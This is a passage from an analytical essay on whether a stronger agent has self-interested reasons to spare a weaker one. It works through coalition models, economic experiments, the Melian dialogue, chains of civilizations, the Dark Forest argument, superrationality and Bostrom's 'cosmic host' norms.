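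This result relies on Michael Chwe's test, under which a move fails if it might lead to an outcome that one of the movers would dislike. Dutta and Vohra show that the test can be too pessimistic. In their small example, one player does not move because it fears that another would then act against its own interest. W can conclude from Chaturvedi's result that expectations might protect it, but it still has to ask whether the other raiders would really turn against a fellow raider.

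### Agreeing on what counts as an attack

V may want to help W and still do nothing. Suppose S gives up if W and V both resist, and resisting lowers V's payoff by 6. If W falls, there is a chance h that S will control V from the next period on, leaving V with 1 per period instead of 13. At a patience of 0.8, that loss has a present value of 48, so V should help if h is above one in eight. But V would lose the 6 without stopping S if W didn't resist too, and W faces the same risk if V doesn't resist.

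In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast analysed a ruler who faces two groups of citizens. The ruler can abuse one group as long as the other tolerates it, and can share some of the proceeds with the second group to keep it tolerant. The groups often disagree about what the ruler may do, so one may object to a tax that the other considers ordinary. If they agree in advance on a few clear limits, both can respond when the ruler crosses one, and each can expect the other to respond.

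Weingast's main example is England. Charles II and James II moved against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. James then turned on the Tories, and in 1688 the two parties united against him. The settlement that followed listed things a monarch must not do, so both parties knew when to act together. Similarly, W and V would do better to agree that no soldier of S's may cross the river than to promise to oppose "aggression", since S could argue for months about whether it had committed any.

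S might welcome such limits. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by Roger Myerson in which a leader's lieutenants can't be sure that the leader will reward them. The leader gets their support by accepting limits and letting them withdraw that support if the limits are broken. They also describe a model by Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer in which members of a ruling party learn when the leadership seizes another member's property, so they have a reason to protect one another. Outsiders don't learn when other outsiders are robbed, so the leadership can rob them one by one. W should therefore make sure that V would hear of an attack quickly and believe what it heard.

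S can also use fear to keep W and V from cooperating. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Gerard Padró i Miquel on rulers whose own supporters put up with bad treatment because they fear a rival group would take power. W may also put up with bad treatment from S if it thinks V would be worse.

### Stopping trade together

Other agents can also help W without fighting, by refusing to trade with S after it seizes W. Suppose S trades on even terms with W and with k other agents that it can't control, and gains 3 from each. If S seizes W and all the others stop trading for good from the next period, S keeps the agreement with W when

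δ ≥ 7 / (8 + 3k).

The same calculation for Hume's creatures, whom S could control at no cost, gives 7 / (1 + 3k).

| Others who would stop trading | Patience needed if W can't resist | Patience needed with Hume's creatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | No patience is enough |
| 1 | 0.64 | No patience is enough |
| 2 | 0.5 | No patience is enough |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The last column gives a partial answer to Hume's challenge, based on self-interest. Even creatures that can't make S feel their resentment are safe from a fairly patient S if three or more of its other trading partners would make S feel it on their behalf. But those partners must be agents that S can't take over and must be willing to lose 3 every period for someone else's sake.

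In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast explained why the medieval merchants in Ertürk's example needed guilds to boycott a ruler together. When trade is flourishing, one robbed merchant's refusal to return is a weak deterrent. Suppose a city earns n × (20 − n) from n merchants. It earns 100 from ten merchants and 99 from nine, so it loses only 1 in each later period if one stays away. If robbing that merchant brings in 15, the city is deterred only if its patience is at least about 0.94. If all ten would leave, the city would lose 100 in each later period, and a patience of about 0.13 would be enough to deter it.

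But an embargo tempts merchants to break it. The first merchant to come back would be worth 19 to the city, so the city could offer that merchant excellent terms and would have good reason to keep its word. Greif and colleagues conclude that merchants need an organization that can punish members who break ranks. When the Hanseatic League, an association of German trading towns, began an embargo of Flanders in 1358, it threatened to expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to tempt some towns away with special privileges, but it came to terms in 1360. A group of weak agents that wants to protect W therefore needs some power over its own members, and that power could also threaten W.

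### Testing the theory on people

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested a simple version of Acemoglu and colleagues' game with players whose powers were 20, 35 and 45. As with Three, Four and Five, any pair can win, and the stronger member of the pair can then take everything. All three should therefore stay together. The players did so less than half the time in almost every game, though more often with experience and slightly more often when the prize was larger.

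Players with 20 tended to propose keeping everyone, and nearly all of them accepted when someone else proposed it. Players with 35 or 45 tended to propose pairing with the weakest player. About half of the players with 20 accepted such offers, although under the theory all of them should refuse.

Accepting can be sensible. A player with 20 gets 20 percent of the prize if everyone stays, but 31 percent in a pair with the player who has 45, provided the stronger partner doesn't then take it all. The weak player should accept if it puts the chance of being spared above 65 percent. If the partner has 35 instead, the threshold is 55 percent. Jandoc and Juarez note that stronger players may spare a partner out of fairness, or in the hope of similar treatment when they are weak in a later game. So W can't count on its neighbours to refuse S, because some will trust S to be decent and others won't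 look ahead.

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested whether weak players avoid a partner that is too strong. One strong player and three weak ones formed coalitions by majority vote to win a prize. In some treatments, they agreed on how to share it when they formed the coalition. In others, they settled the shares afterwards, when a proposal needed more than two-thirds of the winning coalition's votes. If each weak player has 2 votes, a strong player with 3 has 60 percent of the votes in a pair and still needs its partner's consent. With 5 votes, it has 71 percent and can take the whole prize.

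When the players fixed the shares at the start, extra votes made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning coalition. When they left the shares until later, a strong player that could take everything joined significantly fewer winning coalitions and earned less on average. Letting the players discuss their intentions beforehand didn't solve the problem. This is good evidence that S can lose partners by being too powerful if it has no way to bind itself. However, the weak players here could win without the strong one, and W's neighbours may not be able to win without S.

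Evidence from real governments is less direct. Egorov and Sonin cite studies of African governments by Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi, who found large ruling coalitions in which ethnic groups held posts roughly in proportion to their size. Newson and Trebbi, who studied sub-Saharan Africa and China, also reject the view that the winner takes everything. These findings are consistent with the strong leaving the weak in place because they can't safely remove them. But a ruler who feared rebellion might also share posts widely, so the findings alone don't show that ruling groups hold together because each member fears being removed next.

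### Conditions to check

Before relying on other agents to protect W, one should check four conditions.

1. **No agent is stronger than all the rest together.** Count only agents that could act before S had finished with W and moved on. If S is stronger than all of those combined, their foresight doesn't help W, although an embargo still might if S needs their trade.

2. **The agents know one another's powers well enough.** In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, the four weaker agents lead Twenty by only 2. If Twenty were really 15 percent stronger than they thought, it could remove them all. W should also ask which way powers are moving, and repeat the calculation with the powers it expects in a few years.

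3. **The agents whose help S needs look ahead.** Not everyone has to. Three can save itself and Five by refusing Four's offer, even if Four never thinks beyond the first removal. But if Three is short-sighted, Five's excellent foresight is no use to it.

4. **The attackers can't make binding or secret deals with each other.** *Does the grand coalition form?* relies on the opposite assumption to Acemoglu and colleagues. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a coalition acts as a single player and never reopens the division its members signed. Agents that could make such an agreement wouldn't fear being next, so Four and Five could safely remove Three. Secret payments are a similar danger. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) considers agents that divide a dollar in every period, and shows that a coalition with the power to impose a division gets the whole dollar if it can make secret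 transfers, however patient everyone is. Such payments can undo an arrangement that would otherwise share the dollar equally.

The fourth condition is about deals that exclude W. A binding promise from S to W and V together would help both of them, and it might also help S find partners, as it did for the strong player in the experiment by Ke and colleagues. W should therefore worry less about whether its neighbours can make binding agreements than about whether it would take part in making them.

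## Allowing for stronger agents not yet met

S may be stronger than all the agents it knows of combined and still meet one stronger than itself later. Whether that possibility gives S a reason to spare W today depends on how likely such a meeting is and whether the stronger agent would care how S had behaved.

### The Melians' argument

In 416 BC, Athens sent a fleet to demand the submission of Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, presents the talks as a dialogue. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals, so the Melians appeal to Athens's own interest. They ask Athens not to destroy "our common protection", the freedom of anyone in danger to appeal to what is fair. They argue that Athens may need this protection one day, because many people would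 want revenge if Athens fell.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis started from this plea in an experiment on moral appeals by the weak, reported in *Moral rhetoric in the face of strategic weakness* (1994). According to an article in Good Authority, he wanted to know why the Melians gave up arguments about advantage and turned to general moral claims. But in Thucydides the Melians still argue from advantage. They say that Athens has forced them to talk only of interest, and they describe the protection as expedient for both sides.

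The Athenians reply that they aren't afraid of losing their empire, because a rival such as Sparta would treat a beaten enemy less harshly than rebellious subjects would. They add that their subjects would take mercy towards Melos as a sign of weakness. Later they say that everyone rules wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. In other words, they think that they have little to lose, that restraint would harm them, and that nobody stronger would reward it.

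After Melos fell, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. When Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC, Xenophon writes, nobody in the city slept that night, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. Corinth and Thebes wanted Athens destroyed, but in the passage that Livius reproduces in *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, the Spartans refused to enslave a Greek city that had served Greece in its greatest danger. Sparta therefore spared Athens because of its part in the wars against Persia, despite what it had done to Melos.

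### A chain of stronger civilizations

A simple model makes the Melians' argument precise. Civilizations A, B, C and so on each discover the one before, and each is stronger than the last. When B finds A, it can spare A or exploit it. If B spares A, each gets 2. If B exploits A, B gets 3 and A gets 0. Later C finds B and faces the same choice. If everyone exploits, a civilization in the middle of the chain gets 3 from its encounter with the weaker one and 0 from its encounter with the stronger. If everyone spares, it gets 2 from each, for a total of 4 instead of 3. But A can't reward B for sparing it, so B can gain from sparing A only if C rewards B.

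Suppose some civilizations follow a rule under which they treat a weaker civilization as it treated the one before it, and spare it if it never met a weaker one. Let p be the chance that B will meet a stronger follower of this rule. Sparing A costs B 1 for certain and saves it 2 with probability p, so it pays when

2p ≥ 1, or p ≥ ½.

More generally, p must be at least the cost of sparing divided by the loss from exploitation.

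For p to be that high, B must be likely to meet a stronger agent who follows the rule and knows what B did. If each of these three conditions has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, p is 0.51, which is barely enough. If followers also misread one record in ten, in either direction, p has to be at least 0.625. If B has a patience of 0.95, even a certain meeting with a follower 14 periods away is too remote to justify sparing A.

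The same reasoning gives a self-interested answer to Hume's challenge. With Hume's creatures, S gets 29 per period from control and 23 from trade. Suppose that in each period there is a chance h that a stronger follower arrives and stays. If S has controlled W, the follower controls S and leaves it with 2 per period. Otherwise it lets S keep its 23. By controlling W, S gains 6 per period until the follower arrives and loses 21 per period afterwards. Restraint is at least as good when

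h ≥ 6(1 − δ) / (21δ).

S should spare the creatures if h is above about 3 percent when its patience is 0.9, or above about 7 percent when its patience is 0.8. This holds even if W has no friends and nobody S knows of could punish S. It also doesn't matter how many other strong agents would exploit S regardless of what it did, because S can't influence them.

### Where the chain can break

Read literally, the rule undermines its own punishment. Suppose B exploits A. The rule lets C exploit B, but D would then see that C had exploited someone and could exploit C. If C expects to meet a follower of the rule next, it does better to spare B and get 2 from each meeting than to exploit B and get 3 and then 0. B can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it from exploiting A.

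The rule works better if D treats exploiting an exploiter as permitted. C then gets 3 from punishing B and 2 from D, so B has to take the threat seriously. But D now needs to know what B did to A and, if A was itself an exploiter, whether A's exploitation was permitted. D has to trace the record back to the last civilization that spared another. Some of these civilizations may have left only ruins, which makes so much history hard to establish, and C has a motive to lie about B.

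Universal exploitation is also an equilibrium. If no stronger civilization follows the rule, p is zero and B only loses by sparing A. If B is 90 percent sure of meeting a stronger civilization that knows its record, sparing A is worthwhile only if at least 56 percent of such civilizations follow the rule. Everyone in the middle of the chain would prefer universal restraint, but that doesn't help the first few to try it. The Athenians describe this equilibrium when they say that they found the law of the strong already in existence and will leave it to exist for ever.

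The rule also fails if the strongest agent knows it is the strongest. It has nobody to fear, so it exploits the agent below it whatever that agent has done. That agent can foresee this, so it has no reason to spare the next one down, and so on.

Scott Alexander (2014), in *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, shows that the same thing can happen even when a god enforces every promise. He imagines a hundred men, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can always oppress the weaker one at no risk. Suppose someone proposes a ban on oppression in cases where the victim loses exactly as much as the oppressor gains. Mr. 25 wins about a quarter of his encounters and loses the rest, so he seems to have good reason to sign. Mr. 75 would seem to want a ban only where the victim loses more than three times what the oppressor gains.

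But the god enforces the ban only on those who sign it. Mr. 50 knows that nobody above him would sign a ban on even exchanges. If he signed, he would give up oppressing others and suffer as much oppression as before, so he refuses. Mr. 49 then has the same reason to refuse, and so does everyone down to Mr. 2. Mr. 99 would like to ban harm a hundred times greater than the gain, but the only man who could do that to him is Mr. 100, who won't sign. So Mr. 99 has no reason to sign either, and the same reasoning applies to everyone down to Mr. 2.

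Alexander suggests some possible repairs. In one, the men promise restraint only if those above them do the same, but Mr. 100 still won't sign, so this unravels too. Coalitions might help, as they can among agents already present. Making fights uncertain seems more promising. Suppose a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the two men's combined strength. Mr. 100 would then lose about 31 percent of his fights, so he would gain from a general ban on harm in which the victim loses more than about 2.3 times what the oppressor gains, as would everyone else. The ban would have to be conditional on everyone signing, or Mr. 100 could stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint.

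Not knowing one's rank can also prevent the unravelling. Alexander jokes about a planet of perfect game theorists who treat one another kindly until somebody takes a census. In practice, S learns about its rank from the agents it meets. Suppose strength varies at random, S has met k others, all weaker than itself, and it expects to meet N more. The chance that at least one of them is stronger is

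N / (N + k + 1).

This is at least one-half only if N is at least k + 1. If W is the only agent S has met, S needs to expect at least two more meetings. After ten easy victories, it needs to expect at least eleven more meetings, and that assumes every stronger agent follows the rule.

### The lions' reply

Critics have answered this kind of argument with a fable. A lion tells the gazelles that cooperation is optimal, because it will catch one of them anyway and they could save everyone the effort by handing over their least popular member. The gazelles reluctantly agree, the lions multiply, the gazelles die out, and most of the lions starve. A defender of the argument replied that gazelles with any bargaining power would reject this deal, since cooperation doesn't mean submission. That is true, but W may have none.

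The critic then asked how much comfort the last gazelle would take from the idea that some alien might one day punish the lions. A lion that sees no dragons will eat the gazelles that dragon-fearing lions spare, and leave more offspring. This objection is serious because the agents that become strong may mostly be those that never practised restraint. Suppose lions that fear dragons get a payoff of 2, the others get 3, and each group grows in proportion to its payoff. If nine lions in ten fear dragons at first, the fearful lions will be a minority within six generations.

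The best answer is that a very strong agent may lose little by restraint. If W occupies one small valley in S's large territory, S might give up only 0.02 by leaving W alone. With 2 at stake, a 1 percent chance of meeting a follower is enough to offset that loss, and restraint hardly slows S's growth.

### When unseen agents might respond either way

The chain model assumes that unseen agents punish exploitation and reward restraint, but they might do the opposite. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks how much an agent can conclude without assuming anything about unseen agents. The question comes from the Dark Forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should strike any other it detects. Dam reviews sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike and finds that ten assume a known set of players.

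In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found another one nearby. It can strike the other, collaborate with it, or do neither. It then lives through up to n later steps, with a chance a of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. Suppose that, if no unseen agent acts, one course gives it m more expected steps than another. That course is better under every belief that gives a probability of at most w to some unseen agent acting, where

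w = m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Unseen agents could make the better course lose by at most a(n − 1). At the threshold, this possible loss, weighted by w, equals the gain of m, weighted by 1 − w.

Dam's worked case should favour striking if any case does. The other agent will certainly attack in every later step, with a 99 percent chance of success each time. A strike is 90 percent likely to destroy the other agent, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, the agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of the three steps if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does neither. So m is 0.722 and the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

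| Later steps | Threshold if unseen agents may help | Threshold if they never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

If the agent puts the probability that an unseen agent will act above this threshold, some beliefs favour leaving the aggressor alone. For example, unseen agents might be about to destroy the aggressor anyway, then protect an agent that hadn't struck and attack one that had. The threshold drops to 0.039 only because such protectors could keep the agent alive for nearly all of the 200 steps. If nobody would help, it stays near one-half. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the agent can assume that unseen agents are too far away to respond before the fifth.

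The Melians can't use this result to argue for mercy, because it counts equally against every course. For collaborating with a partner that would collaborate in return, compared with neither collaborating nor striking, the threshold is 0.459 over sixty later steps. It rises to 0.85 if unseen agents never help, so collaboration can be better supported than a strike. Merely leaving the other agent alone has no such advantage, and its threshold is always below one-half. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". The only exception is an agent that knows every course but one would destroy it.

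Dam even describes a case in which an unprovoked strike protects the striker. A strong predator has already found the agent and has only one attack. The strike reveals the agent to a weak predator, which attacks first and usually fails. The strong predator then thinks the agent is less likely to be there, so it attacks elsewhere. In Dam's figures, the striker is present for an average of 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 for an agent that does not strike.

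For the chain, this means subtracting from p the chance r that B will meet a stronger agent that exploits B for having been gentle. Restraint is worthwhile only when 2(p − r) is at least 1. With p at 0.6 and r at 0.15, it is 0.9, so restraint isn't worthwhile.

There is some reason to expect p to be higher than r. The reverse rule, under which agents spare exploiters and exploit the gentle, isn't self-enforcing. If B has exploited A, the rule requires C to spare B, but D would then exploit C for having been gentle, so C would do better to break the rule. The original rule is self-enforcing once it is amended to permit punishment. But a strong agent might still take gentleness for weakness, as the Athenians expected their subjects to, and attack the gentle for that reason.

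### Agents that never interact

Some philosophers and decision theorists argue that S can have a reason for restraint even if no stronger agent ever learns what it did, because S's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Defecting pays more whatever the others do, but each person gets $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate.

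Now suppose that all twenty think alike about such problems. A participant who cooperates should expect most of the others to do the same. Hofstadter calls cooperation on this basis superrationality. Cooperating is better if it raises each other participant's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. But one participant's cooperation doesn't cause anyone else to cooperate. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect if one takes it, recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory, which counts only the action's effects, usually recommends defecting.

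This reasoning can apply even when agents can help only those below them. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, each person can give $5 to the next person on a long list or keep $2, and nobody knows their own position. The recipient can never repay the giver. But the person above faces the same choice and probably thinks in the same way, so it makes sense to give if doing so raises the chance of receiving by more than 2/5. In the chain of civilizations, where a civilization loses 1 by sparing another and 2 by being exploited, sparing must raise the chance of being spared by more than one-half. This threshold is the same as before, but here no civilization needs to know what another did.

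Oesterheld applies this to a civilization that discovers a primitive one. The stronger civilization's advisers find the primitive one's defences laughable and recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Their leader should refuse if the decisions of civilizations in this position are correlated strongly enough. Appearances don't matter, because no other civilization is watching. A leader who only pretends to be merciful should expect similar leaders to pretend too.

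Knowing one's position causes the same problem as in Alexander's case. The first person on the ladder has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2, and each person below her in turn then has reason to do the same. Oesterheld thinks cooperation survives if people commit themselves before they learn their positions, or if they are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning where they stood. Civilizations might even hide from one another to preserve their ignorance, because if they all advertised their power, the strongest would realize that it had nobody to fear.

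Oesterheld also limits who benefits. S can leave out agents that don't reason superrationally at all, because every agent that does knows it would be safe from this exclusion. Hume's creatures, who are weak in mind as well as body, might therefore be left out. Excluding anyone else is risky, because it suggests that similar agents are looking for reasons to exclude S. Oesterheld adds that superrationality has few implications for dealings on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about what others will do, so a large state shouldn't rely on it when deciding how to treat a small neighbour.

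Even in a vast universe, the gains from cooperation may be small. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyses agents with different aims that never meet but can each devote some resources to the others' aims. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and the value each gets grows with the square root of the resources spent on its aims. The table shows the best symmetric deal for different beliefs about how common the other kind is.

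| Chance that another agent is of the other kind | Share of resources given to its aims | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain shrinks quickly because an agent that thinks the other kind is rare expects little help from it and has reason to give it little help. Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

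Treutlein leaves open what the fall-back should be. The agents hold no talks that could fail, so it isn't clear what each would have done without the deal, or whether threats should count. Treutlein also shows that cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. W could be that third agent, so cooperation among distant strangers isn't necessarily good for the weak.

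### Norms found by reasoning

Critch thinks that agents who never meet are more likely to agree on general norms than to make particular trades. Without simulating the others in detail, each could ask which norms agents asking the same question would accept. Critch expects respect for boundaries to be one of these norms, because almost any agent has an inside and an outside, and asking for consent before crossing a boundary is a simple rule. This rule would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

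Critch uses Payor's lemma, a result in logic, to show that this needn't be circular, even though each agent is waiting for the others to endorse the norm. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps the norm, and suppose that everyone will keep it once they have a proof of the sentence "If x is provable, then x is true."

1. If x is true, the quoted sentence is true as well, since its conclusion holds.
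2. So if x is provable, the quoted sentence is provable.
3. By assumption, a proof of the quoted sentence makes everyone keep the norm. So if x is provable, x is true.
4. Step 3 is the quoted sentence, and the agents have just proved it. So everyone keeps the norm.

The lemma shows that agents with this disposition can rely on one another without an endless regress. It doesn't show that S would gain by having the disposition, and an S that could control W without any loss to itself might prefer not to have it. Critch accepts that agents can break such norms, unlike the laws of physics, and doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

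The researcher Wei Dai asks why these agents would settle on norms at all. Each civilization might instead work out its ultimate aims, express them as a single measure of value, and merge that measure with everyone else's. Agents with one merged aim would not need boundaries between them. Dai adds that many of these agents may be AI systems that other civilizations built by accident, which makes their agreements even harder to predict.

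Critch replies that merging is dangerous without some protection, because another agent could exaggerate its preferences to get more weight. The method of merging matters too. Suppose S and W agree to maximize a weighted sum of their payoffs, and S gets twice W's weight because it makes twice as much. If they can transfer payoffs freely, the sum is largest when S gets all 36 and W gets nothing. Under Nash's rule, with separation as the fall-back, they return to 23 and 13. W would therefore want to agree on the method before giving up its boundary, and needs S to respect that boundary until then. This is a good reply for W, but S might prefer the weighted sum.

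*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers norms among the most powerful beings that exist. Bostrom thinks such beings probably exist, because the universe may be infinite, we may live in a simulation, or there may be a god. They could develop norms through contact, as people do, or by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom's main concern is how people should design superintelligent AI, but the argument would apply equally to an S that expects to join such a society or come within its reach. S would be prudent to respect the norms if these beings might treat it according to how it had behaved.

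S would still need to know what the norms are. Bostrom lists several ways of deciding how much each civilization's wishes count, including giving each civilization one vote and giving more powerful civilizations more votes. If more powerful civilizations get more votes, the norms might allow S to control W. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions: that advanced civilizations are rational, that they can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, that some of these preferences bind others, and that a superintelligence could discover them. If each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before, all five would hold with a probability of about 17 percent. If S stood to lose 2, it should then give up at most 0.34 to comply, even if compliance was sure to prevent the loss when all five assumptions held.

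According to the same essay, some advanced civilizations might not enforce anything because they are indifferent to events elsewhere, hiding, or sleeping for billions of years until computing becomes more efficient. The essay also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a stronger party imposes rules with negligible effort. If one being were far stronger than all the others and made S spare W, W would be in the same position as Pettit's worker with the indulgent employer.

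### Less reason for restraint as power grows

These self-interested arguments all weaken as S becomes stronger. A powerless agent would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an agent that knows it is all-powerful has nothing to gain by cooperating. Most agents are somewhere in between. The table assumes that S will meet ten more agents, that every stronger one follows the chain rule, and that S would lose 2 if one of them exploited it.

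| Share of agents weaker than S | Chance that one of the next ten is stronger | Most that S should give up to spare W |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 65% | 1.30 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 0.19 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.02 |

A stronger S may also lose less by restraint, as with the small valley, but that loss won't necessarily fall as fast as the risk. Norms that agents reach this way will therefore probably favour the strong. They may forbid S to destroy W for a trivial gain but still let it take W's harbour.

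Uncertainty about rank may not last either. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilization may no longer have. In a chain of 100 civilizations, universal restraint is worth 0.99 more on average than universal exploitation to a civilization that doesn't know its place. But the strongest civilization loses 1 under universal restraint, so it gains nothing by restraint once it knows its rank. An updateless S would still show restraint, because it would follow the policy that was best before it learned its rank.

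Bostrom's moral reasons don't depend on meeting a stronger agent. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if they are strong enough to shut it and nobody stronger will ever board.
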